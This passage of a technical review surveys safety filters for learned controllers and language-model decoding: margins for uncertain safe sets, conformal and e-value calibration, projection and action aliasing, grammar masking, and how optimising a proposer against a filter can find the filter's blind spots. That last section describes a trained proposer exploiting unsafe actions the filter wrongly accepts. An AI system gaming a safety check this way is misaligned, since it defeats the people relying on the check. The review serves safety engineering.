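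The formula applies only if L is more than about 2.5cσ. Below that, moving a proposal always increases the expected total loss, so the filter should leave it alone. Above that, we still have to compare correcting with the best margin to doing nothing. For a proposal at distance D outside the estimated boundary, the expected total loss is c(D + m) + L(1 − Φ(m/σ)) if the filter corrects it and LΦ(D/σ) if it doesn't. With L = 3cσ, correction is slightly better when D = σ (2.42cσ against 2.52cσ) and worse when D = 2σ (3.42cσ against 2.93cσ). With L = 1,000cσ, correction is better until D is nearly 1,000σ.

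The same reasoning applies to proposals that look safe. A proposal 0.5σ inside the estimated boundary has a 31% chance of being unsafe, but minimal correction leaves it unchanged. With L = 1,000cσ, moving it to 3.46σ carries a penalty of about 3cσ and reduces the expected loss from 309cσ to 0.3cσ. Proposals deeper than 3.46σ should stay where they are. The best rule in this model is therefore minimal correction onto a smaller set. In the earlier example with two motor commands, requiring a score of 4.2 instead of 4 moves the proposal (1, 0) to (1.64, 1.28) instead of (1.6, 1.2). The correction grows from 1.34 to 1.43, and the filter also moves proposals that score between 4 and 4.2.

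This calculation covers a single correction, and a filter may make ten a second. If the proposer keeps pushing against the boundary and each step brings a new error, one failure in 3,700 corrections means a failure about every six minutes. No fixed margin prevents failure in the long run if errors can be arbitrarily large. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore offers two types of guarantee for linear systems. The first holds forever but requires bounded disturbances, while the second allows unbounded disturbances but holds only with a chosen probability over a limited time.

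### Errors that repeat every time

Some errors don't average out. Suppose the vehicle's speed toward a wall may be at most half its distance per second, but its distance sensor always reads one metre too long. When the vehicle touches the wall, the sensor still reads one metre, so the filter still permits 0.5 m/s. A driver who keeps trying to go faster than the filter allows therefore hits the wall at that speed on every approach.

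An engineer who looked only at the scatter of the readings might find a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and choose a margin of 0.35 metres. The vehicle would still hit the wall, at 0.33 m/s. The margin also has to cover the one-metre offset, which repeated readings can't reveal because they all share it. Finding the offset requires comparing the sensor's readings with the true distance. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) works out which extra terms in the barrier condition protect against errors in the measured state. Its design doesn't require knowing the size of the error in advance.

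A margin also helps little when the estimated set doesn't account for a hazard at all, as when the input to Mootz and colleagues' maze filter omitted the block.

### Worst-case bounds

The oldest approach is to assume the largest error that could occur. Suppose a machine's motion depends on an unknown constant θ, such as drag, through an extra term F(x)θ in its equation of motion. If the size of θ is at most θ_max, the robust barrier condition is

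∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u − θ_max||∇h·F(x)|| ≥ −α(h).

The subtracted term is the most that the unknown could reduce the rate of change of h. If a slope could add up to 0.5 m/s to the vehicle's speed towards the wall, the speed limit becomes 0.5d − 0.5. At 6 metres, the limit is 2.5 m/s instead of 3 m/s. On level ground, the vehicle never gets closer than 1 metre.

If the bound is correct and some available input always satisfies the condition, the system stays in the safe set forever, for every allowed value of θ. But a large θ_max can leave no available input that satisfies the condition, even when a safe input exists, as Kamaldar (2026) points out in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*. The margin also does not shrink when conditions are mild. In Kamaldar's simulations of a car, a robot and a drone, a filter that estimated θ as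 it ran stayed safe throughout and recovered the performance that robust methods lose. Its guarantee assumes that θ stays constant.

When the uncertainty is about an obstacle's position, the filter can enlarge the obstacle instead. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions and Constrained Convex Generators* (Matias and Silvestre, 2026) computes a region that must contain the obstacle, given limits on its motion and on the measurement noise. The filter then makes the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle out of the whole region. In one simulation, readings could be off by 0.2 units and came every 0.1 seconds, and obstacles could move in any direction at up to 0.5 units per second. The region therefore had to grow by up to 0.05 units on each side between readings. The vehicle avoided both obstacles, and the regions became tighter once the estimator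 had five readings to combine.

A limit on the disturbance at each moment can be both too strict, because it allows for the worst disturbance lasting forever, and too weak, because it offers no protection against a brief gust that exceeds the limit. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) instead limits the total disturbance over time. It defines J(x) as the smallest total disturbance that could cause a failure from state x while a fixed fallback is in control. The filter is designed to keep J above a budget D, and it switches to the fallback if J drops to D. If J is exact, the system is safe against every disturbance whose total stays below D.

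A simulation by So and colleagues tested this with a robot crossing a crowd of five agents. The agents moved at 0.9 m/s, while the robot could reach only 0.6 m/s. Under the usual worst-case method, small limits gave too little protection and large ones kept the robot from crossing. Their filter achieved a better trade-off than that method did at any limit they tried, but they learned J with a neural network, so the guarantee no longer held.

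The robust condition above tightens the limit on how fast h may fall now, but a robot can still enter a state where no input will meet that limit later. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (2026) compares tightening the limit with shrinking the safe set, and finds that only the smaller set reserves enough room for the whole encounter with a moving obstacle.

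### Probabilistic bounds

If the worst case is very unlikely, a designer may prefer to accept a small probability p that the error exceeds the margin. Many filters work in discrete steps and require h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), where x′ is the next state and γ sets how much of h the system may lose in one step. When x′ is uncertain, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, replace this with

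E[h(x′)] − s√((1 − p)/p) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

where E[h(x′)] is the expected value of h at the next step and s is its standard deviation. By Cantelli's inequality, the original condition then holds with probability at least 1 − p, whatever the shape of the distribution. This generality is expensive. For p = 1%, the margin is 9.95 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution.

Over H steps, the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − p)^H. This bound is 37% when p = 1% and H = 100. Guaranteeing 99% safety over 100 steps requires p to be about 0.01%, which raises the margin to nearly 100 standard deviations, compared with 3.7 for a normal distribution. The guarantee assumes that the mean and variance are right and that the distribution of disturbances doesn't change. The paper also gives versions that use recorded disturbances instead of a known mean and variance. These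 add a second probability, the chance that the recordings were unrepresentative.

*DR2-MPPI* (2026) uses a related idea in a planner that has to cross traffic. The planner guards against every probability distribution within a certain distance of the estimated one. In simulation, an ordinary risk-aware planner collided in 52 of 100 runs. The new planner collided in 67 with its protection set to zero and in none with the protection on. A fixed safety distance of 1.88 metres also eliminated collisions, but the average cost of a run was 9.95 instead of 7.29. Both versions kept the same effective clearance, so the difference came from how the planner applied the margin.

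A margin that is too optimistic can be worse than a conservative one. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), a filter that learned the model's error as it ran used a 60% confidence interval, because a wider interval made it too cautious at the start. This filter violated the safety condition, while the worst-case filter stayed safe but kept the largest distance from obstacles.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the margin from recorded errors without assuming a distribution for them. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, apply it to a vehicle that has to estimate its state from noisy position readings. They record M test runs in which they also know the true state, and note the largest estimation error in each run. After sorting these M errors from smallest to largest, they take as the margin the one in position

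k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − p)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. They used M = 500 and p = 0.05, so k was 476, and the 476th smallest error was 0.0742. If a new run is like the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the margin with probability at least 476/501, just over 95%.

The filter then enlarges the obstacles by this margin, plus a small allowance for how much the error can grow between readings, and projects the proposal as usual. This guarantees that the vehicle stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 95%. In a simulation of the vehicle passing between two obstacles, more than 95% of runs were safe because other parts of the design were also cautious.

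This method would catch the faulty distance sensor, since the recorded errors would all include the extra metre. But it wouldn't catch a sensor that somebody knocked out of place after the recordings. It requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run could swap places with any recorded run without changing the probabilities. A change in conditions or further training of the proposer against the filter breaks this assumption. The coverage is also an average over runs, so it can be much lower for a difficult starting point.

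Changing the margin changes how the vehicle moves, which can change the errors. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore recalibrate until the margin stops changing. In their example the errors didn't depend on the controls, so the experiment doesn't show how well recalibration works when they do.

### Adaptive switching thresholds

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the margin while the system runs. A neural network estimates how safe the proposed action is, and at the next step the filter uses a new observation to calculate how much too high the estimate was. The margin is a high quantile of past overestimates, the 1 − p_t quantile. The filter passes a proposed action only if the action's estimated safety exceeds a threshold by at least the margin. Otherwise, it switches to a learned fallback instead of projecting.

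After each step, the filter updates the share:

p_{t+1} = p_t + λ(p − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss reduces p_t by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each success raises p_t by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from p by at most (max(p₁, 1 − p₁) + λ)/(λT). If p₁ is also 0.2, this bound is about 3 percentage points after 600 steps.

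This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it is weak. It limits only the average number of misses, so the misses could all happen in the few seconds when the car is next to an obstacle. It also applies to the network's own safety values, which may not match the actual danger.

In one test, a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles, using only camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

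| Filter | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | none | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, p = 0.4 | 44 | 416 | 1.3 |
| Adaptive, p = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter had far fewer unsafe steps than the fixed one while using the fallback about as often, which suggests that it intervened at better moments. However, the safety ratings were estimates from the same network that the filter used, not counts of collisions. Huriot and colleagues also reported only one fixed threshold, the one they thought best balanced safety and performance, and a stricter one might have narrowed the gap.

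### Testing margins while the system runs

A filter could start with a very large margin and reduce it as evidence accumulates. But if it checks the evidence at every step, a lucky streak will eventually make too small a margin look safe. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses a statistical test that remains valid however often the filter checks.

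Their filter makes the smallest correction v that satisfies

h(x̂′) − m ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

where x̂′ is the next state that the model predicts under v. At the next step, the filter measures the loss, which is how far h fell short of the prediction. For each candidate margin m, it tests the hypothesis that the loss exceeds m with probability at least p. The evidence E against this hypothesis starts at 1, and after each step the filter multiplies it by

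1 + λ(p − Z),

where Z is 1 if the loss exceeded m and 0 otherwise. If the hypothesis is true, E can't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The filter certifies the margin when E reaches that level.

With p = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, each step without an exceedance multiplies E by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. The threshold is 20, so 62 steps in a row without an exceedance are enough to reach it. An exceedance cancels about 12 steps without one.

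A certificate shows only that the risk was below p at some time during the test. To use it later, the filter also needs a bound on how much the risk could have risen since then. The filter uses the smallest certified margin whose risk, including this possible rise, stays within a limit p₀. If no certified margin qualifies, it returns to the largest margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, this keeps the risk within p₀ at every step of the run. The guarantee assumes that the designer knows a largest margin that always works and always leaves some permitted input, and has a correct bound on how quickly the risk can rise.

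Trakas and colleagues simulated 200 runs of a robot in a maze, with p₀ = 0.3, p = 0.25 and δ = 0.2. They compared their method with the adaptive update rule described above and with a related method, quantile tracking.

| Margin | Average, as share of the largest | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk exceeded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24.9% | not reported |
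| Adaptive update rule | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Tests with e-values | 52% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Largest margin throughout | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(The last column counts unclear cases as exceedances.) Quantile tracking and the e-value tests used almost the same average margin and broke the barrier condition about equally often. They differed in timing, because quantile tracking sometimes used a small margin when the risk was high. With the e-value tests, crossing the maze took 51.3 seconds on average, compared with 54.4 seconds with the largest margin. With cruder bounds on how quickly the risk could rise, the filter stayed at 97% of the largest margin and saved almost no time.

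A 30% risk at each step is high. The vehicle can break the barrier condition without hitting a wall, but the theorem's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100% just five steps after certification becomes possible. The test also needs accurate measurements. If the distance sensor reads one metre too long, the predicted and observed distances are both wrong by the same amount, so the filter records no loss. It could then certify a margin of a few centimetres while the vehicle drives into the wall.

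## The case for changing what is proposed

A margin makes each corrected proposal safer, but the filter still has to correct it. Many researchers see frequent corrections as a sign that the proposer is badly matched to the rule, and would rather make safe proposals likely than keep repairing unsafe ones. Suppose half of corrected proposals are still unsafe after projection, as in the earlier model of random errors. A proposer that needs correction in 400 of 1,000 steps then causes about 200 violations, while one that needs it in 10 causes about 5, provided the proposals that pass are well inside the set.

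A proposer that does not account for its filter may never improve. Oh and colleagues note that in earlier control studies, policies that did not account for their filter kept attempting unsafe actions, and the repeated overrides made the system chatter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn in *CBF-RL* that even a policy trained behind a filter "may never internalize the constraint", in which case it will always need the filter.

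### How action aliasing hides the way back

Action aliasing, in which the filter maps different proposals to the same action, is one reason a policy can fail to learn from its corrections. In the earlier example with two motor commands, the rule is u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 4, and the filter moves the proposal (1, 0) to (1.6, 1.2). It also moves (1.5, 1) and (0.6, −0.8) there, because all three proposals lie on one line perpendicular to the boundary. Corners make aliasing worse. If the rule is that neither command may exceed 1, every proposal with both commands above 1 becomes (1, 1).

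Markgraf and colleagues describe the general case of a convex safe set. At each boundary point, the directions that lead straight out of the set form the normal cone. Projection maps every proposal in that cone to the same safe action, so all of them have the same consequences and earn the same reward, however far outside the set they are.

Many learning algorithms train two networks. A critic estimates the long-run reward of each action, and an actor proposes actions, adjusting them in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. Suppose the best action is (3, 2), well inside the safe set, and the value of any other action is minus its squared distance from (3, 2). The actor starts by proposing (1, 0). Moving straight towards the boundary doesn't change the executed action, so an accurate critic shows no improvement in that direction. Only movement parallel to the boundary raises the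 estimate, so the actor moves that way until it reaches (1.8, −0.4), which the filter corrects to (2.4, 0.8). This is the best action on the boundary, but its value is −1.8 instead of 0, and the filter has to correct every proposal.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that a perfect filter need not lower the final reward, because the theorem assumes an algorithm that finds the best policy. Switching to a fallback gives the learner even less information than projection does. As *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out, the executed action then no longer depends on the proposal, so even moving the proposal sideways doesn't change it.

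### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

A designer can treat the projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. In the first approach, the agent has no information about the filter, and the critic learns the value of raw proposals, including unsafe ones. Any ordinary learning algorithm works without changes. In the second approach, the projection is the last layer of the policy. The critic then only has to evaluate safe actions, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal would change the corrected action.

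For a proposal outside a half-space, that calculation uses the matrix I − aaᵀ/||a||². With a = (1, 2), its rows are (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.2). At the start of the example, the critic's signal is to move the executed action from (1.6, 1.2) by (1.4, 0.8), straight to the best action. Multiplying by the matrix turns this into (0.8, −0.4), which is parallel to the boundary, and the actor ends up at (1.8, −0.4) again. The matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that it removes at least one direction. Gros and colleagues prove that in general only directions along the active constraints remain. At a corner in the plane, no direction remains, so the actor receives no signal. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) calls this the zero-gradient problem and avoids it with a learning rule that never differentiates the projection.

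Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the projection is part of the policy or part of the environment. For algorithms that choose actions at random and whose critic evaluates only states, even the individual training updates are identical. The approaches differ for deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in the same state. For these policies, aliasing always removes a direction from the training update if the projection is part of the policy. If the projection is part of the environment, aliasing removes that direction only when the critic is accurate, because an imperfect critic's estimates may slope towards the safe set by accident.

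### Penalizing the size of a correction

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter acts:

penalty = w||u − v||²,

where u is the proposal, v is the corrected action and w is a weight. At (1.8, −0.4), the penalty is 1.8w, and it shrinks as the proposal approaches the boundary. The critic can now distinguish the aliased proposals. Once exploration carries a proposal into the safe set, the ordinary reward leads it on to (3, 2). In principle the penalty doesn't make the best policy any worse, since a policy can avoid it by proposing the safe actions directly. (A policy that adds random noise to its proposals can't avoid it entirely if the best action is on the boundary.)

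When the projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the missing direction. Some researchers instead add the squared size of the current correction directly to the quantity that the actor minimises. This moves proposals to the boundary of the safe set but not into its interior, and it doesn't account for later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the sum of current and future penalties for each raw proposal. This critic resembles the learned cost-to-go from the quadrotor filter described earlier, but it changes the proposer instead of the filter.

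They tested these remedies in four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns for deterministic policies, using the best of four weights for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, present correction | Policy, second critic |
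|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Treating the projection as part of the policy was clearly worse on three tasks when no remedy was used, and several training runs failed to converge. Adding a remedy made it match or beat the other approach, but training took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long. Returns varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one approach is better.

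Penalties in the reward had mixed effects. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 reduced corrections per run from 194 to 46 and improved the return. On the energy task, a weight of 1 eliminated corrections, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. In the navigation task, safety and performance conflict because the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. When a stochastic policy was trained on this task with a weight of 2, corrections rose from 57 to 100 per run and the return fell from −19.5 to −56.1. A penalty can therefore disrupt learning even if, in principle, it need not reduce the return.

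*FAITH* (2026) leaves out the penalty for a related reason, to keep a safety term from competing with performance. It trains the task policy through the filter on the task reward alone, and separate networks learn what is safe.

### Fewer corrections without more safety

A penalty on corrections teaches the proposer where the filter's boundary is, which may differ from the true limit of safety. If the rule should require a score of 4.2 but the filter requires only 4, a proposal scoring 4.1 is unsafe but incurs no penalty. If the best action is (3, 2), training moves proposals to a score of 7, where an error of 0.2 in the boundary is harmless. But if the most rewarding actions are outside the safe set, the policy learns to propose actions on the filter's boundary, as it did in the navigation task. An error in that boundary then affects its actions as much as projected ones, even though the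 filter makes no corrections. If the filter misses a hazard completely, as the maze filter did when its input left out the block, its corrections can't teach the proposer to avoid that hazard.

Frequent corrections can also mean that the filter is wrong. That maze filter refused many safe actions. A proposer trained to avoid refusals would learn to stop proposing them, and the engineers would no longer see the refusals that might have alerted them to the problem. The number of corrections measures how much the proposer and the filter disagree, so it can be low even when both are wrong.

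### Removing false resting points

Changing the proposer can solve a problem that tuning a barrier filter cannot. In the earlier example, a point got stuck on top of a round obstacle because its controller, with velocity (−6x₁, −x₂), pulled it back to the top faster than the slope let it drift away. If we change the controller to (−x₁, −x₂), the pull is weaker than the drift, and the point slides round the obstacle. The only false resting point left is at the top, and any small sideways nudge frees the point from it.

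Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) automate this search in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. They simulate the filtered system from 512 random starting points and measure its distance from its goal during each run and at the end. They then adjust the controller, the barrier's rate α and the weights that define distance between inputs, and repeat. Each adjustment keeps the controller stable when it runs without the filter, and the filter keeps the system safe throughout.

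They tried the method on a point moving in a plane:

- In a disc-shaped safe set, the original controller had two false resting points, one of them stable. After training, none were visible.
- With one round obstacle, training replaced a stable false resting point with an unstable one.
- With five elliptical obstacles inside a rectangular area, the original controller had three stable false resting points and one unstable one. After training, all the remaining ones were unstable, and the point reached its goal from every sampled start.

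These are simple systems, and sampled runs can't prove that no trap remains. The method also can't always succeed, because in the case Mestres and colleagues constructed earlier, every linear controller has a stable false resting point under the filter. But the experiments show that a controller that works perfectly without the filter can still be a poor proposer.

### Drafting freely before constraining the text

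A language model's proposals depend on its context as well as its weights, so a designer can change the proposals without training the model. Reddy and colleagues first let the model answer freely, then place this draft in its context and generate the final answer with masking. The permitted tokens are the same as they would be without the draft, but the model gives them more probability.

In the earlier example, the model gave a brace or bracket a total probability of 0.3, so masking had a KL divergence of about 1.2. If the model has already written out its answer and only has to put it in the required format, that probability might be 0.95, and the divergence would fall to 0.05. The divergence can also fall at every quotation mark and field name, which reduces the total correction over the text. If the model writes several drafts, the method can keep the final answer that needed the least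 total correction.

On GSM8K, with a strict JSON format, drafting raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0%. The three largest models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, gained 2 to 10 percentage points. Masking lowers accuracy, and the table shows how much of that loss drafting can recover on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Its figures are percentages of correct answers.

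| Model size | No required format | Masking | Draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the format in the prompt without masking lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, so most of the loss came from masking. Drafting recovered about three quarters of the total loss for the smallest model but less than half for the two larger ones.

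Greater feasible mass is probably only part of the explanation. A draft also gives the model space to write out its working, which the JSON record lacks. A model could predict every brace with certainty and still get the sum wrong. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need drafts that make the format likely but contain no working.

### Reinforcement learning under a grammar

Training can also make a model more likely to produce valid text in the first place. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) have a model produce four valid outputs for each input, three by random sampling under the mask and one by beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output on how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training makes an output more likely if it scores above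 the average of the other three. This method needs no correct answers from people.

The frozen model calculates these scores without the mask, because otherwise a text could score well even if the mask had forced the model to produce it. The first score therefore partly penalizes the size of the correction.

The table compares the original and trained models on three tasks: translating English into written sign-language notation, assigning topics to scientific abstracts, and picking out names in text. All scores are out of 100, and every model used the mask.

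| Model and task | Original | Original with beam search | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, sign language | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| 1 billion, topics | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| 1 billion, names | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| 8 billion, sign language | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| 8 billion, topics | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| 8 billion, names | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Across these models and one of intermediate size, the average gain over the original was 9.8 points. Beam search still did better on names but takes about three times as much computation per output.

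Reliable gains required both scores. Training only on the output's likelihood favoured uninformative answers. Training only on reconstruction reduced the larger model's result on names from 75.2 to 59.7. Tuccio and colleagues also note that a new grammar requires new training. A mistake in the rule would carry over into the weights, so a model trained under an incomplete type checker could learn to avoid correct programs.

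### Whether to keep the filter

The main objection to relying on a better proposer is that training doesn't guarantee that any single action is safe. A robot that acts ten times a second and proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 steps will do so about every 100 seconds. Much lower failure rates are hard to confirm by testing, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure.

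Yang and colleagues nevertheless remove the filter after training. They work with humanoid robots, which have limited onboard computing power and noisy estimates of their own state. During training in simulation, a barrier filter corrects the robot's proposals, and an extra reward term discourages proposals that break the barrier condition. The trained policy then controlled a real Unitree G1 robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Their theorem shows that the barrier guarantee nearly holds if the time steps are short, but it covers only the filtered simulation, not the unfiltered robot. The Snake experiments showed that agents can depend on their shields, so success on one robot is limited evidence that other policies can do without their filters.

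The usual answer is to improve the proposer and keep the filter. *FAITH* and Chen and colleagues do this for control, while Reddy and colleagues and Tuccio and colleagues keep the mask for text. The filter provides whatever guarantee its estimated safe set supports, and the better proposer makes corrections rarer or smaller. The system still has to run the filter at every step, and changing the filter may require retraining the proposer. Training also isn't possible when the designer can't modify the proposer, as with a controller supplied by another company.

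## Whether errors in the safe set grow when a system is optimised against it

Training a proposer behind a filter usually makes corrections rarer, but it also gives the proposer many chances to find unsafe actions that the filter wrongly accepts. The positions above first disagree here. Engineers who set a margin from recorded errors, or who rely on a classifier's error rate on test data, assume that the figure still holds for the proposer they deploy. If training or selection has since made that proposer better at earning reward behind the filter, the true error rate may be much higher.

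### How selection multiplies a small error rate

Suppose a proposer has 100 options, and ten are unsafe but more rewarding than all the others. The filter passes every safe option, and it passes each unsafe one independently with 10% probability. On average, 90 safe options and one unsafe option pass, so a random choice among them is unsafe about 1% of the time. A proposer that picks the most rewarding option that passes makes an unsafe choice whenever at least one of the ten passes, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

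The filter is equally accurate in both cases. It would have to pass only about one unsafe option in 1,000 to bring the second figure down to 1%.

This result depends on unsafe options being the most rewarding. If reward were unrelated to safety, the most rewarding choice would be unsafe about 1% of the time, and if unsafe options had the lowest rewards, it would never be unsafe. The result also depends on the filter's errors being independent. If all ten unsafe options share one blind spot, so that the filter passes either all of them or none, the 65% falls to 10%. But if the same situation recurs, a learner that has found the blind spot can use it every time.

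Decision analysts call a related effect the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that if we estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, we should expect its true value to be lower than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject quotes their example of three options that are all worth 0, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment (the estimate minus the true value) is also 0.85. With 100 such options it would be about 2.5. In a correction to the paper's figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Errors then have less influence on which option is picked.

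The curse applies directly to a filter that picks the action with the highest safety score. For a proposer that maximises reward, it matters only to the extent that reward and danger are correlated. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value we expected beforehand. For instance, if true values vary as much as the errors do, we should halve each estimate's distance from the average. A filter could adjust its safety scores this way, but the designer would need to know how large the errors are for the new proposer.

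### A margin that failed on trained policies

In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) measured what happens to a margin when the policy changes. The paper is a revision of an earlier study. After auditing that study, they repeated every experiment, and they no longer support its claim that the margin predicts how well the filter works.

Their barrier filter uses a Koopman model, which turns the state into a longer list of features z whose changes are roughly linear:

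z′ ≈ Az + Bu.

The barrier condition is then linear in the action u, as the usual quadratic program requires. The data for fitting the model came from recordings of a collection policy, usually an already trained policy with a little random noise added to its actions. The margin was the 95th percentile of the model's errors on held-out recordings.

On fresh runs of the collection policy, coverage (the share of errors within the margin) was between 0.94 and 0.96. It was far lower on other trained policies. Across four simulated quadrotor tasks, the median was between 0.31 and 0.80, and coverage for the worst policy was 0.03. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, coverage fell as low as 0.002. Coverage was lower for policies whose actions differed more from those the collection policy would have taken in the same states. The rank correlation was −0.90 for stabilising a quadrotor in two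 dimensions and −0.80 in three.

This happened because the recorded actions varied too little. A model can fit such data perfectly and still be badly wrong. Suppose the true rule is x′ = x + u and the collection policy always chooses u = −0.5x. Every recorded step then satisfies x′ = 0.5x. The model x′ = −u fits these data exactly, but it gets the sign of the action's effect wrong. If a new policy chose u = 1 at x = 1, the system would move to 2, while the model would predict −1.

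In the quadrotor data, only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. The model's estimates of how the four motors affect vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, so the estimate for one motor had the wrong sign.

Kushwaha and Biron tried several repairs. Raising the noise from 0.02 to 0.3 brought the motor errors in three dimensions to between −25% and +12%. Refitting all the models with more varied data raised median coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 0.88 and 0.96. Recalibration alone, which recomputed the margin from the new policy's own runs but kept the model that was wrong about what the motors do, also restored coverage. But the margins became 5 to 13 times larger, which left the motors too little power to satisfy the altitude constraints reliably.

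These experiments show the effect of a shift in behaviour, not deliberate exploitation. The trained policies acted in ways that the collection policy hadn't, and the model was wrong about those actions. Kushwaha and Biron ran each policy without its filter when they compared the repairs, so it couldn't exploit the filter during the test. Their measure of coverage also counts errors in the harmless direction. A policy that moved equally far from the data for reasons unrelated to reward might have had the same low coverage.

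The filter can cause such a shift by itself. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which a position x must stay at or above 0. The true motion is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, but the model has ẋ = u, which is the wrong direction. A collection policy that always applies u = −0.3 is safe, because x only rises. With a target coverage of 90%, its recorded errors give a margin of about 1.34. The filter then requires

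u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x.

At x = 0.5, the filter raises u to about 1.09 to push x up, but x falls at 1.6 per second. From every starting point between 0 and 1, the system leaves the safe set within two seconds. Without the margin, the filter would never have applied a positive u, and the system would have stayed safe.

Their remedy is to update the margin in rounds, each time adding an allowance for how much the new margin could change the errors. The allowance covers changes in the margin, but not further training of the proposer. Updating in rounds isn't always necessary. Calibrating once worked well in a pendulum test. In a maze with 17 obstacles, calibrating once gave 67% coverage instead of the intended 90%, but every run stayed safe.

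### Errors matter only near the boundary

Coverage can be poor even when safety is perfect, because most errors have no consequences. Kushwaha and Biron define an action's surplus as how far it exceeds the filter's requirement, which already includes the margin. They prove that a step breaks the barrier condition only if the model's error in the dangerous direction is larger than the margin plus the surplus. If the margin is 0.1 and the surplus is 0.3, an error of up to 0.4 does not break the condition.

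They call a step near active if the surplus is smaller than the margin. The table shows how often steps were near active for policies trained behind the filter with the improved models. Walker is a simulated two-legged robot. Both Walker and HalfCheetah had to stay below a speed limit.

| Task | Steps near the boundary | Coverage on those steps | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
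| Quadrotor tracking, two dimensions | 2.8% | 0.96 | 0.10% |
| Pole on a cart, tracking | 18.5% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Walker | 68.7% | 0.97 | 1.91% |
| HalfCheetah | 99.0% | 0.95 | 4.81% |

The last column roughly equals the share of steps near the boundary times the share of errors there that exceed the margin. The quadrotor and HalfCheetah have almost the same coverage, but HalfCheetah breaks the condition about 48 times as often because it is nearly always at the limit.

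This result lets us test whether projection makes errors in the safe set matter more. Projection moves an unsafe action only as far as the set's boundary, so only the margin built into the set protects it from those errors. An error is therefore more likely to matter on any single corrected step than after a deeper correction.

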